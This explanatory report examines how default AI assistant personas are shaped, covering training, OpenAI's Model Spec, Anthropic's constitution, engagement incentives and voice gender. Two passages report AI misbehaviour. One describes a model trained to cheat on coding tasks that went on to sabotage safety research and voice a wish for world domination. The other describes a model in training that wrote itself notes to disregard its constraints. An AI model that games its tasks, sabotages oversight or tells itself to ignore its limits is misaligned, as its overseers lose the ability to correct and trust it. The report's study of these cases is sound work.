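# Who chooses an AI assistant's default persona, and how engagement incentives shape the choice

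## What is a default persona, and who has a hand in setting it?

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a program that answers typed or spoken requests in ordinary language. Every assistant has a default persona, which is the manner, voice and apparent character it has before the user changes any settings. The persona is largely separate from the information in an answer, so an assistant can give much the same information in a different manner.

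Suppose a learner driver in Britain types, "I failed my driving test today. How soon can I take it again?" A cool assistant might say only that the next test must be at least ten working days away. A warm one might also say it is sorry, add that plenty of good drivers fail first time, and ask whether the learner wants to go over what went wrong. A flirtatious one might give the same waiting period, but add that it would happily have let the learner drive it home and that the next examiner is lucky.

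Each reply gives the same rebooking rule, but the warm one ends with a question, which invites another message. The question may be meant kindly, or it may be there because the company wants long conversations, and nobody can tell which from the reply alone.

Three traits matter most here. Warmth is how much the replies express care, encouragement and interest in the user. Gender presentation covers the cues in voice, name, avatar and wording that lead people to perceive an assistant as male, female or neither. The three typed replies above have almost none of these cues, but a recorded voice would add them immediately. Flirtatiousness is how readily an assistant shows romantic or sexual interest, and it ranges from refusing to flirt, to playing along when a user starts, to flirting unprompted.

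Warmth is easy to confuse with sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of the truth or the user's own interest. An assistant that consoles a learner who failed a test is being warm, but it is being sycophantic if it blames the examiner without knowing how the test went. Attachment is a user's emotional bond with the assistant, so it describes the user rather than the persona. Researchers measure it in various ways, such as by how much distress someone reports at losing access. Most people might not become attached to a warm persona, and some might become attached to a cool one, so the link between warmth and attachment needs its own evidence.

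### The layers of a persona

These traits accumulate from more than one source, starting with text that people wrote long before anyone planned an assistant. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict how documents continue, across a vast collection of articles, forum threads, stories and code. According to Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, predicting a story or an argument well requires predicting how its characters would speak, so the language model learns to portray many characters. Given a document laid out as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, it will then produce what a character called the Assistant would plausibly write next. On this theory, later training refines that character without changing its basic nature. Anthropic even writes that it wouldn't know how to train an assistant that was not human-like.

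The company has only loose control over this layer. It chooses which text goes in and in what proportions, but it did not write most of that text, and human writing is full of kindness, flirting and gendered ways of talking. The company can still choose text with personality in mind. In September 2026, OpenAI was recruiting researchers to work with its pretraining teams on data mixtures and other "upstream choices that shape downstream personality", according to its job listing *Agent Post-Training, Personality*.

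If the theory is right, it is hard to adjust one trait without changing others. Anthropic found that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. The proposed explanation is that the model inferred what sort of character cheats and took on that character's other traits. These other behaviours disappeared when researchers explicitly asked for the cheating during training. By the same logic, a company that trains hard for warmth might get unintended related traits, perhaps flirtatiousness, though the coding experiment didn't test this. Anthropic is unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the theory explains, and whether it will still hold as later training becomes more extensive.

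That later training is called post-training. It gives a model its conversational manner, and it is the stage where the company has the most control. It usually relies on a reward signal, a score for the model's responses that is used to make high-scoring kinds of response more likely. In a common version, people compare two responses to the same message and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their picks and then scores new responses in bulk without human involvement. Suppose the people comparing answers pick the consoling reply to the learner driver slightly more often than the curt one. Training can then make the model warmer across thousands of unrelated conversations, even though nobody wrote a rule about warmth.

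Ordinary users contribute too. In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT‑4o update that it later withdrew for excessive flattery. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's explanation, describes starting from written principles and then teaching the model to apply them with the help of signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Anthropic took another route with the Claude 3 models, adding a step it calls character training. According to Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024), researchers wrote a list of traits in the first person. They had Claude generate messages relevant to each trait, such as questions about values or about Claude itself, and then produce several responses to each message with the traits in view. Claude ranked the responses by how well they fitted the traits, and the researchers used the rankings to train a preference model, which supplies the reward signal. Users rate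 nothing in this process, but researchers choose the traits and closely check by hand how each one changes the model's behaviour. One trait expresses a wish for a warm relationship with users but adds that they should not see it "as more than it is". Another says that Claude has no body, image or avatar. The list therefore sets warmth directly, and affects flirtatiousness and gender presentation indirectly.

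A user may give a thumbs-up just because they enjoyed being flattered. Ranking responses against a written trait leaves out the user's enjoyment, but it also gives users no say, so they can't push back at that stage if staff choose a bad trait. OpenAI and Anthropic differ in emphasis, since OpenAI also has written principles and Anthropic's description dates from 2024.

The next layer is the behaviour document, a company's published statement of how its models should act. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Such a document can in principle cover any of the three traits, but it changes a persona only as far as training or instructions carry it out. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as "an interface, not an implementation" and says that OpenAI usually aims for it to describe behaviour zero to three months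 ahead of the present. The Spec is written mainly for people. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is written primarily for Claude, is used directly in training, and is the "final authority" with which Anthropic wants all its other guidance to agree. Anthropic also concedes that Claude may not live up to it.

A system prompt is a set of instructions that the company or an outside developer places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. It changes how the assistant behaves without retraining the model. When OpenAI was working to remove the flattery from ChatGPT, it said it would refine both its training techniques and its system prompts. Within the limits set by the training and the provider's rules, a system prompt can change all three traits, for example by giving the assistant a woman's name, asking for brisk replies, or telling it to play somebody's boyfriend. OpenAI writes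 the system prompt for ChatGPT, but when another firm builds an app on OpenAI's model, that firm writes most of the app's system prompt.

Voice and avatar carry gender presentation most strongly. They can also alter the other two traits, since the same sentence can sound bored, tender or suggestive. Product and design staff control both, along with the actors and voice directors they hire. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as covering the model and not the entire product, so these choices fall at least partly outside the behaviour document. Voice may be becoming more important. OpenAI released a new voice model, GPT-Live, in July 2026, and Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* relayed writer M.G. Siegler's view that voice is close to becoming a primary way of using computers. If so, more people will use assistants whose voices suggest a gender.

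Finally, users can adjust the persona through written custom instructions, a choice of voice, ready-made personalities and, in ChatGPT, controls for warmth. The provider decides which of these settings exist and how much each one can change. Users can change warmth and gender presentation fairly freely, but flirtatiousness only where the provider allows it.

A user can also shift a persona without changing any settings. OpenAI sorts its defaults by how easily they can be overridden. Truthfulness and objectivity are "user-level" and should change only in response to an explicit instruction. Tone and style are "guideline-level", so the model may adapt them to hints in the conversation. For example, a learner driver who jokes may get a joke back. Two people who have never touched a setting can therefore get noticeably different degrees of warmth from the same default persona.

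### Scores, tests and return rates

A company can learn only so much from reading transcripts about whether a new version of a persona is better than the old one. It can also run an A/B test, in which it gives random groups of users different versions and compares their behaviour. For example, half of a sample might get the cool reply to questions like the learner driver's, and half the warm one. Because users are assigned at random, a difference between large groups probably comes from the persona and not from the kind of people in each. During the test, the product has two default personas, and users usually don't know which one they are talking to.

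The company often compares versions using an engagement metric, which measures how much people use a product. Examples include session length, the number of people active each day, and the return rate, which is the share of users who come back within a day, a week or a month. In an invented example, if 60 out of 100 people who got the warm version return within a week, and 57 out of 100 who got the cool version do, the warm version scores three percentage points higher. A real test would need far more than 200 people to detect so small a difference. People may come back because of good advice, flattery, loneliness or a question left hanging at the end of a reply, and the return rate doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

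An engagement metric can influence a persona in at least two ways. Staff can use it as a reward signal in training, so that the model drifts towards whatever raises it, or managers can use it to choose between finished versions. Those choices can favour the clingier version each time, even if no version was trained on engagement.

Job listings and policy statements give mixed evidence on whether engagement shapes the default persona. OpenAI's listing for personality researchers includes studying "explicit and implicit user signals" to learn which behaviours create trust, satisfaction, continued use and successful outcomes. A listing is weak evidence of what ends up in a reward signal, but this one shows that the people shaping the persona are expected to look at whether users keep coming back. However, OpenAI commits in the Model Spec to optimising responses for user benefit and not for revenue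 or "non-beneficial time-on-site". That wording leaves the company to decide which time is beneficial. Anthropic reported in 2024 that many people found Claude 3 more engaging. It called this a possible side effect of character training, not the main goal, and added that an excessive desire to be engaging seemed an undesirable trait in a model.

### The people who do the work

Before language models, an assistant's personality was mostly the work of writers. The companies behind Siri, Alexa and Cortana employed them to script replies to jokes, insults and marriage proposals, and employed voice directors to cast and record the actors. They controlled a narrow range of behaviour tightly, so if the assistant turned down a proposal, a particular person had written the line. Writers still matter in current systems, but they now mostly write descriptions of a character, and training turns those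 descriptions into behaviour that no one scripted word for word.

At OpenAI, a group of about 14 researchers called Model Behavior was long responsible for this work. In September 2025, TechCrunch's *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT’s personality* reported that the group was joining Post Training, the larger team that improves models after pretraining, and would report to its head, Max Schwarzer. Joanne Jang, who had founded and led Model Behavior, left to start OAI Labs, a new group within the company to invent and prototype interfaces. The merger could mean that personality work had moved closer to the core of model development, or that it had lost its own team.

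Both leaders, Schwarzer and Jang, have since left OpenAI. By July, Platformer was listing them among the year's departures. Schwarzer had announced in March 2026 that he was moving to Anthropic to work on reinforcement learning, which is training that uses reward signals, according to exchange4media's *OpenAI’s VP of Research Max Schwarzer joins Anthropic* (2026).

The function has outlived them and seems to have spread. Job listings that were online in August and September 2026 point to at least three groups with a claim on personality:

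- The Model Experience team shapes "the default character and behavior of ChatGPT", in the words of OpenAI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist- Personal AGI, Model Experience*. Its means are human data, evaluations, reward models and post-training, and it professes "an opinionated view" of what good interaction looks like.
- A Personality & Model Behavior team, which keeps most of the old name, studies how individual users want ChatGPT to behave. According to OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist*, it wants models that feel "uniquely tailored to each user".
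- The personality group within Agent Post-Training works on the agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks on a computer. OpenAI describes its goal as a "strong, tasteful default" that can adapt to different people.

The first two belong to a larger team called Personal AGI, under post-training. Their aims conflict somewhat, since tailoring a persona to each user leaves less of it to be set by a common default. How they settle disagreements is not public.

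The Model Spec draws on a wider group of people than any of these teams. OpenAI reports that anyone at the company can propose changes, that dozens of people have contributed text, and that a cross-functional group of stakeholders approves the final version. Research, product, safety, policy, legal and communications staff all give input. OpenAI published the latest revision, which reorganised the document around five values, on October 29, 2026, alongside *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. This breadth means many people can catch a mistake, but no one in particular is accountable for it, which doesn't help an outsider who wants to know who decided that ChatGPT should be as warm as it is.

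Anthropic's arrangement centres on a more visible individual, Amanda Askell, a philosopher by training who worked at OpenAI before joining the group that founded Anthropic. Askell leads the team that shapes Claude's character and is the primary author of the constitution. In an interview that October for *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?* (Valentine, 2026), Askell summed up the work as "mostly teaching the models what it is to be good". Askell told Big Technology that the team wants Claude to behave like a well-liked traveller who adjusts to local customs and people without pandering, and added that we rarely think of people who are just trying to engage us as good company.

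Other people at Anthropic also help shape Claude's default persona. The company's alignment researchers, who work on keeping models honest and safe, see developing and implementing the "ideal persona" for Claude as part of their job, according to the team's page, *Alignment*. A separate group studies how Claude affects people's wellbeing and relationships and feeds its findings into changes in Claude's behaviour, as Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* explains. Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's research on how models should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependency, joined the alignment team in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. With Schwarzer's move two months later, two people who had held senior posts close to ChatGPT's behaviour now work for OpenAI's main rival. Evidently few people have this experience, and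 they carry their habits and methods between companies.

Outside developers also set default personas. A firm that sells a tutoring service or a companion app (a product sold mainly for friendship or romance with an AI character) can rent a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and write a persona for it, with a name, a backstory and a tone of voice. Under OpenAI's "chain of command", its ranking of whose instructions prevail, developers can override the model's defaults but not its hard rules. The developer's persona is the default for people who use the app. They may never learn which company trained the model, and that company may have designed it to have a quite different manner.

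### How many people start from the default

How much a default persona matters, and how strong the incentive is to get it right or to exploit it, depends on how many people keep it. There is little evidence on this. In its account of the April 2025 update, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and conceded that a single default could not suit them all. It described the controls that users had or would soon get, but gave no figure for how many people use them.

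ChatGPT's audience has doubled since April 2025, when it had about 500 million weekly users. CTV News reported 900 million in late February 2026, and OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* puts the number at more than 1 billion. Even if half of them changed the persona, a remarkably high rate for any software setting, about 500 million people a week would still use the one the company picked.

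Probably far fewer than half of users change the persona, because they would have to know the setting exists and have noticed something they dislike. The learner driver sees only one of the three replies and has nothing to compare it with. A reply that is slightly too warm doesn't look like a design choice the way an ugly colour scheme does. Complaints are also a poor guide, because they come from people who noticed a problem.

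At this scale, even a small effect can also involve many people. A change in manner that brought back one extra user in a hundred would be hard to notice in any single conversation, but it would mean some 10 million more people returning. If the same change left one user in a thousand with an attachment they would not otherwise have formed, that would be a million people. OpenAI reports in the same announcement that advertising in ChatGPT, which helps fund the free version, has reached an annualised revenue rate of $1 billion, so additional use now has a more direct commercial value than when the consumer business relied on subscriptions.

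## What do companies' published documents say the persona should be?

More than a billion people start from ChatGPT's default, so OpenAI's public commitments about it matter. OpenAI and Anthropic publish the fullest accounts of how their models should behave. Microsoft AI released a draft of its own in September 2026, and Google, Meta and xAI (the maker of the assistant Grok) have published less. The persona questions to check in each document are how warm the model should be, whether it may encourage people to rely on it or come back, how far it may go in romantic or sexual role-play, whether it has a gender or may seem human, and how much of this a developer or user can change.

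### Who can change what

OpenAI is the most precise about who can change which rules. Its *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025 version) gives every instruction a level of authority. OpenAI's own system messages, developers and users cannot override root-level rules. Only OpenAI can vary system-level rules, for instance by product or by the user's age. Developers and users can change the user-level and guideline-level defaults, which rank below these.

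| Level | What it takes to change the rule | Rules about the persona at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Root | A new version of the Spec | The model must not pursue revenue or upselling as a goal |
| System | A decision by OpenAI | No erotica outside artistic, scientific and similar contexts |
| User | An explicit instruction from a developer or user | "Love humanity", "Be interesting and interested", "Be curious" |
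| Guideline | An instruction, or a cue in the conversation | "Be warm", "Be suitably professional", no unprompted personal comments |

OpenAI's Model Spec puts warmth at the guideline level, the lowest level of authority. A user who types in clipped, irritable sentences can therefore make the assistant less warm without asking, whereas it should stay curious until someone tells it to stop. OpenAI puts as many instructions as possible at the guideline level to avoid being paternalistic. It also promised that personalisation in its own consumer products would never override anything above that level. So the Spec allows ChatGPT to become warmer towards a person based on past chats.

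### How warm

The style section of the October 2025 Spec describes something like a friendly colleague. OpenAI asks for humour, kindness and a "frank, genuine friendliness" that doesn't turn saccharine or lapse into therapy-speak ("Be warm"). It also wants the model to sound "like a colleague, rather than a close personal friend", and not to assume closeness unless instructed otherwise ("Be suitably professional"). If people ask about its principles, the model may say that it loves humanity or is "rooting for" them ("Love humanity").

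The examples are more informative than the adjectives, because OpenAI marks replies as wrong for being too warm as well as too cold. In one example, a user complains on a Sunday night about dreading Monday. The approved reply agrees that the feeling is real, suggests planning something small to look forward to, and asks whether anything in the week appeals. OpenAI rejects as hyperbolic a version with an epic breakfast, hype songs and a coffee emoji. In "Be interesting and interested", a new birdwatcher wants help with small yellow birds. One rejected reply is accurate but transactional, and another asks three questions in a row and seems overeager. By this standard, the warm reply to the learner driver in the previous section would probably pass, since it offers sympathy, some perspective and one relevant question.

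The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec sets out five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance, and the model's style should now adapt to what people prefer. A new subsection explains how the model should use conversations, memories and other context to work out those preferences. OpenAI kept some stronger defaults, such as approaching questions objectively. The model may take a side when a user or developer explicitly asks it to, but must not do so merely because it guesses that the user would like to hear it.

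OpenAI's general reason for the revision, given in the announcement, is that more capable models need to understand human values and use judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. OpenAI had already written in March 2026 that some rules existed only because earlier models weren't capable enough to work out the right behaviour. For example, the Spec once told models to show their working on hard calculations, which later models learned to do in training. On this view, a rule about tone can be removed once the model can judge which tone suits the situation.

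Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, thinks this confuses style with the model's attitude towards people. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found that references to kindness had gone, and that "Love humanity" and "Be curious" had lost their own sections, though traces of them survive. Mowshowitz would have moved them up the hierarchy, objecting that "Loving humanity is not a 'style' to then retire." Few people would mind if a preference for short paragraphs varied from user to user, but whether the model is well disposed towards people seems a different kind of question, and putting the two under one heading made it easy to remove both.

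OpenAI can partly answer Mowshowitz, because "care" is one of the five values. But as Newsroom America relays it, care means attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following social and professional norms, and doing reliable work. This describes a conscientious professional, a less warm ideal than the old one. OpenAI's March post also supports Mowshowitz's case. In it, OpenAI said it writes rules down even for very capable models because "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" on questions of value. How affectionate an assistant should be with a lonely person looks like that kind of tradeoff. OpenAI seems right about emoji and paragraph length, but Mowshowitz has the stronger argument about kindness, though he concedes that the new Spec is much like the old one in practice.

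The revision also makes ChatGPT harder for outsiders to criticise. Under the 2025 text, anyone could compare a gushing reply with the Sunday-night example and call it a violation. But the reply is a problem under the 2026 text only if it isn't what the user prefers, and OpenAI is much better placed than an outsider to say what users prefer.

Anthropic's January 2026 version of Claude's constitution lists warmth among the traits the company hopes Claude has, along with curiosity, calm, directness, openness and courage. It mostly explains what good character involves and lets Claude decide how warm to be in a given reply. Mowshowitz says that OpenAI relies on rules of action while Anthropic relies on character and virtue, and he thinks the October revision widened this difference. Still, both companies now leave tone largely to the model's judgement, since OpenAI deleted its guidance and Anthropic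 never wrote much.

### Reliance and return visits

One example in the October 2025 Spec bears directly on whether an assistant may invite people back. A user tells the assistant, "Don't tell the others but you're my favorite AI". In the approved reply, the assistant promises to keep the secret, says the kind words mean a lot, and adds, "I'm looking forward to many more conversations together". OpenAI rejects a reply in which the assistant says being a favourite doesn't mean much to a large language model. The example appears under "Love humanity", shortly after an instruction not to pretend to have feelings.

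OpenAI's example of good manners includes a line that leads the user to expect a continuing relationship. OpenAI presumably regards "it means a lot" as ordinary politeness, like a shop assistant's "lovely to see you", and the exchange is jokey and the rejected reply graceless. But a model could accept the compliment without saying it looks forward to anything, and a model that learned from the example could reasonably generalise it to people who are not joking.

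Other passages in the same Spec are in tension with it. The model's questions should be meant to help it serve the user, "not merely to keep the conversation going". When a user says goodbye, the model should say goodbye too, and OpenAI marks "Is there anything else I can help you with?" as a violation. In voice mode, the model should normally answer a plain factual question without asking a follow-up. But OpenAI also tells the model not to end a conversation that the user hasn't finished.

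OpenAI addresses emotional reliance by asking the model to remember that it is an "ever-patient, always-available entity" and to consider how its replies affect people emotionally. In the accompanying example, a user is grieving for a father and feels that friends are tired of hearing about it. The approved reply suggests a support group, a therapist or a personal project in the father's memory, and then offers to listen. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* reports that an update to the Spec made explicit that the model should support and respect users' real-world relationships. The wording for teenagers is firmer, and OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* lists encouraging offline relationships and trusted resources among four guiding commitments.

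The root-level ban on pursuing revenue covers only what the model may aim at while it is talking to someone. In OpenAI's example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading, and the model should point out that the free plan may be enough. A model could follow the ban and still have a manner that OpenAI selected because people came back for it. The company's commitment on time-on-site does cover its own intentions, but only for use that it judges non-beneficial.

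The 2026 revision adds a principle that could apply to users' reliance on the model. In a passage Mowshowitz reproduces, OpenAI writes that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" is failing at its job. The model should also consider how the user might respond after learning about an overlooked consequence or having time to think. OpenAI's examples are an angry email and a choice that is hard in the moment. The same reasoning would apply to someone who enjoys talking to ChatGPT until two in the morning and wishes they didn't. However, the model may only raise the point and must leave the decision to the user.

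In its constitution, Anthropic accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend who cares about us is engaging, and it considers flattery and fostering isolation corrosive. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

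Since 2024, Anthropic has also published the system prompts for its Claude app, which are blunter than the constitution. In the early 2026 prompts, it told Claude never to ask a person to keep talking to it, express a wish for them to continue, or thank them merely for reaching out. A Claude model that followed those instructions could not give OpenAI's approved answer to the compliment. This difference over one friendly sentence is the clearest disagreement between the two companies on persona. OpenAI does not routinely publish ChatGPT's system prompts, so outsiders can't check whether it softens or strengthens the example there.

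### Romance and sex

The October 2025 Spec has a clear rule on explicit content but only indirect rules on flirting. At the system level, OpenAI tells the model not to generate erotica except in contexts such as science, history, news or art. If a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, the model should write the tension but leave out the explicit details. Developers and users can't lift this restriction. OpenAI noted that many developers and users had asked for a "grown-up mode", and that it was exploring how to allow erotica in age-appropriate contexts. Because the rule is at the system level, OpenAI could allow erotica for some users without changing any root rule. Newsroom America's summary of the October 2026 changes mentions no changes on sexual content.

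Non-explicit flirting falls under guidelines written for other purposes. Under these, the model should not assume closeness or make unprompted personal comments. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks about the weather, and the model wrongly calls it a beautiful day for someone with the user's sense of style. The flirtatious reply to the learner driver would break the same guideline. But context can override these guidelines. A user who flirts first has arguably provided that context, and a developer can write a girlfriend or boyfriend persona. Under the October 2025 text, then, an assistant should not start flirting, but little stops it from joining in, at least with adults. With users under 18, OpenAI tells the model to take extra care over romantic or sexualised role-play.

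Claude's constitution describes the character Claude should have, but it has no passage devoted to romance or flirting, so readers have to guess how Claude would respond to a user's romantic advances. Its absolute prohibitions include sexual material involving children. Anthropic lets businesses that build on Claude give it another name and personality, and compares Claude to an actor who plays many parts while keeping the same values. A separate document, Anthropic's usage policy, bars customers from using Claude for erotic chats.

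### Gender, and seeming human

Neither company's document has a section on the model's own gender. The October 2025 Spec has rules on accents, interruptions and the formatting of mathematics, but none on whether the model should present as male, female or neither, or how it should answer a user who asks its gender. OpenAI does tell the model to treat all demographics equally, but that instruction is about how the model treats users.

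OpenAI's closest example is about voice. A user asks the assistant to speak like an old lady, then to put the same question in a more intelligent way. The approved reply keeps the old lady's voice and changes only the wording. In the rejected reply, the assistant "shifts into a male voice". OpenAI uses the example to show that the model shouldn't make changes nobody requested, and it also happens to guard against linking intelligence with men. But gender comes up only in passing, as part of a user's request, and the example doesn't cover which voices OpenAI offers or which one a new user hears first.

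OpenAI calls the model "it" throughout the 2025 text. The 2026 version also replaces "the assistant" with "GPT", a proper name that is not recognisably a man's or a woman's, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic also calls Claude "it", and explains in the constitution that the pronoun is not meant to imply that Claude is a mere object. That explanation is about what kind of entity Claude is and doesn't address gender.

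The Spec may omit the gender of voices simply because OpenAI doesn't mean it to cover the whole product. Still, neither company has published a standard for the gender of its assistant's voice, though the staff who cast voices may follow written internal rules.

OpenAI tells its assistant not to pretend to be human or to have feelings, but still to answer pleasantries naturally. If a user says they feel sad and asks how the assistant is, it can reply, "I'm chugging along as always." OpenAI treats a joke about cosmic rays getting it down as pretending to have feelings, and a flat statement that language models have no feelings as unnatural. If a user asks whether it is conscious, the assistant should express uncertainty, and OpenAI marks both a confident yes and a confident no as violations.

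Anthropic says Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know, and a business that gives Claude a different persona can't override this rule. A denial within role-play that the user has set up doesn't count as deception, because it isn't a sincere assertion. OpenAI's instruction not to pretend to be human is in a user-level section of the Spec, so a developer could in principle override it explicitly, subject to the Spec's other rules and OpenAI's usage policies. Anthropic's rule therefore gives a firmer guarantee to someone using a companion app without knowing which company's model is behind it. Neither company tries to make its model sound less like a person in general.

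### What other companies publish

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* is the newest of these documents. The company released it for public consultation in September 2026, so the text may still change. It applies to MAI models, which Microsoft trains itself. Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, has long relied on OpenAI's models too, so the Code may not describe the model a Copilot user is talking to. Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of Microsoft AI, argued in an August 2025 essay that companies should build AI for people, not to be a person. He wanted AI to show as few apparent signs of consciousness as possible. That is a stronger position against human-likeness than either OpenAI's or Anthropic's, though an executive's essay commits a company to less than a code does.

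Google and Meta had published nothing of comparable scope by early 2026. Google's policy guidelines for its Gemini app mainly list things Gemini should not produce, including pornography and erotic content. They do not cover the persona's warmth or gender.

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it included a suggested system prompt for developers. The prompt describes a "companionable and confident" conversationalist who can tell when a user just wants to chat or vent and who never lectures. It shows what manner Meta thought would appeal, but it is only a suggestion and doesn't govern the Meta AI assistant inside WhatsApp or Instagram. The public learned from a leak what Meta's own rules allowed its chatbots to say in romantic conversations.

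xAI publishes instructions in place of principles. It began posting Grok's system prompts online in May 2025, after an unauthorised change to one of them had Grok bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A published prompt has one advantage over a behaviour document, in that it is the text the model actually receives and not a statement of hopes. It can also be startlingly direct. By late 2025 the safety instructions that xAI had posted for Grok placed no restrictions on fictional sexual content involving adults, including dark or violent themes. But a prompt comes without reasons, the company can change it overnight, and it leaves out everything that training has already put into the model. xAI also sells several characters under the Grok name, and the main assistant's prompt is no guide to how the others behave.

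### The persona "of equals"

In September 2026, persona text circulated that appeared to contradict all of OpenAI's published guidance. It told a model that it answered to no corporation or government, that its relationship with the user was "one of equals", and that it need not feel obliged to be subservient. The headline of a TechRadar opinion column, *View your relationship to the user as one of equals*, presented the text as OpenAI trying to build a persona that makes AI our equal.

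The text comes from one of six incidents that OpenAI disclosed on September 16 in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, where misalignment means behaviour that departs from what people intended. OpenAI did not write it as a persona for its products. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that during a training run for an unreleased version of OpenAI's Astra model, the model left notes for its own future work, and some of those notes included instructions to disregard its normal constraints. This happened 27 times. Marcus Williams, a researcher at OpenAI, called that relatively infrequent but still a cause for concern.

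The mistake is understandable, because the note is written in the second person and reads like a system prompt. The model had presumably seen many such prompts, including those hobbyists write to free a chatbot from its rules. But OpenAI's 2025 Spec calls the assistant "fundamentally a tool", and the company published the note as an example of something going wrong. The incident does show that a persona can get into a model's working notes without any staff member choosing it, which no behaviour document can rule out in advance.

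### Do the models behave as described?

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't fully follow the Spec, and it did so again with the 2026 version. In its March post, it gave several reasons. Training may lag behind changes to the text, can accidentally teach the opposite of what the text requires, and can never cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

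To measure the gap, OpenAI released a set of tests called Model Spec Evals alongside that post. The company tried to cover as many of the Spec's assertions as possible, with a few examples for each, and charts the results by section for successive models. It interprets the results as real and broad improvement, though it attributes a small part of the effect to judging older models against policies written after them. A few examples per assertion can show that a model ignores a rule altogether, but they are less likely to catch a model that is slightly too affectionate in its fortieth message to the same person. The October 2026 revision also removed much of the text that a style test would check against.

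OpenAI has paid closer attention to emotional reliance. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August 15 and October 3, 2025 versions of GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the newer version, and reports that responses falling short of its standards in sensitive conversations dropped by 65 to 80 per cent. In deliberately difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, the newer version met those standards 97 per cent of the time and the older one about half the time. OpenAI has since added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new releases.

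The jump from about half to 97 per cent in seven weeks suggests that a company can change this side of a persona quickly once it decides to work on it. The default model of August 2025, which hundreds of millions of people were using, failed about half of these hard cases. OpenAI wrote the standard and built the test, and language models graded the replies. The addendum's main score measures whether a reply avoided content that OpenAI disallows, so a permitted but slightly clingy reply would pass.

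OpenAI has also looked for failures in real use, using AI judges to search for conversations in which the user's mood got worse. It reported on its alignment blog that Spec violations were about twice as common in those conversations. OpenAI stresses that it uses mood to decide where to look and doesn't train models to improve users' mood. The method is sensible for finding assistants that are wrong, rude or unhelpful, but badly suited to finding excessive warmth, because a person who is being flattered or growing too fond of the assistant may get happier as the conversation goes on.

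The best-known outside test of companionship behaviour is INTIMA, which Lucie-Aimée Kaffee, Giada Pistilli and Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face published in August 2025. They drew on psychological theory and users' accounts of their relationships with chatbots to define 31 behaviours, and wrote 368 prompts to elicit them. They gave the prompts to Google's Gemma-3, Microsoft's Phi-4, OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude-4, and sorted each reply by whether it reinforced companionship, maintained a boundary or did neither. All four models reinforced companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries, though the balance differed markedly between them, and different companies' models maintained boundaries on different subjects.

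INTIMA doesn't measure whether a model follows its maker's document, and a reply can reinforce companionship without harming anyone. Newer models have replaced all four models tested, and the prompts don't reproduce a friendship built up over months. Still, the result fits the documents fairly well. OpenAI's approved answer to the compliment, which mentions many more conversations to come, would probably count as reinforcing companionship, so a model could score badly on INTIMA by doing what the October 2025 Spec recommends. The finding is more awkward for Claude, because Anthropic had said in 2024 that it wanted Claude to be warm without letting users see the relationship as more than it is.

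## Who chose the gender of assistants' voices, and for what reasons?

The makers of Siri, Alexa, Cortana and Google Assistant wrote little about voice gender in company documents. They explained their choices mostly in interviews and emails to reporters, often years after launch. Some explanations come from people who took part in the decisions, and others from spokespeople, professors and analysts trying to work out the reasons afterwards.

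### Siri, Alexa, Cortana and Google Assistant

Apple launched Siri in October 2011 with a woman's voice in the United States and a man's in Britain, and has never said why. It didn't return messages from Good Morning America around the launch. Eight years later it still had nothing to add, according to Business Insider's *A UN study suggested it's sexist for voice assistants*.

Siri's American voice seems to have existed long before the product. In July 2005, the voice actor Susan Bennett spent four hours a day reading nonsense sentences for a speech company called ScanSoft, and nobody told her what they were for, according to The Hustle's *A Q+A with Susan Bennett, the original voice of Siri*. ScanSoft later merged with Nuance, which supplied Siri's speech. The man behind the male voice, Daniel, described doing the same kind of work for ScanSoft, according to MacRumors' *Siri Voice Actress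 Susan Bennett Reveals More Details* (2017). Apple has not confirmed that the American voice is Bennett's, but an audio forensics expert was certain that it is, according to MacRumors' *Atlanta Voice Actress Susan Bennett Comes Forward* (2013).

The existing recordings explain why Apple had these voices available, but not why it gave Americans the female voice and Britons the male one. Gruber (2021), a blogger who covers Apple, suspects the company used whichever voice sounded best in each country. Dag Kittlaus, a co-founder of Siri, wrote that Siri was "genderless from the beginning", with male and female defaults in different places. That fits the male British voice but not the name, since Siri is a Scandinavian woman's name.

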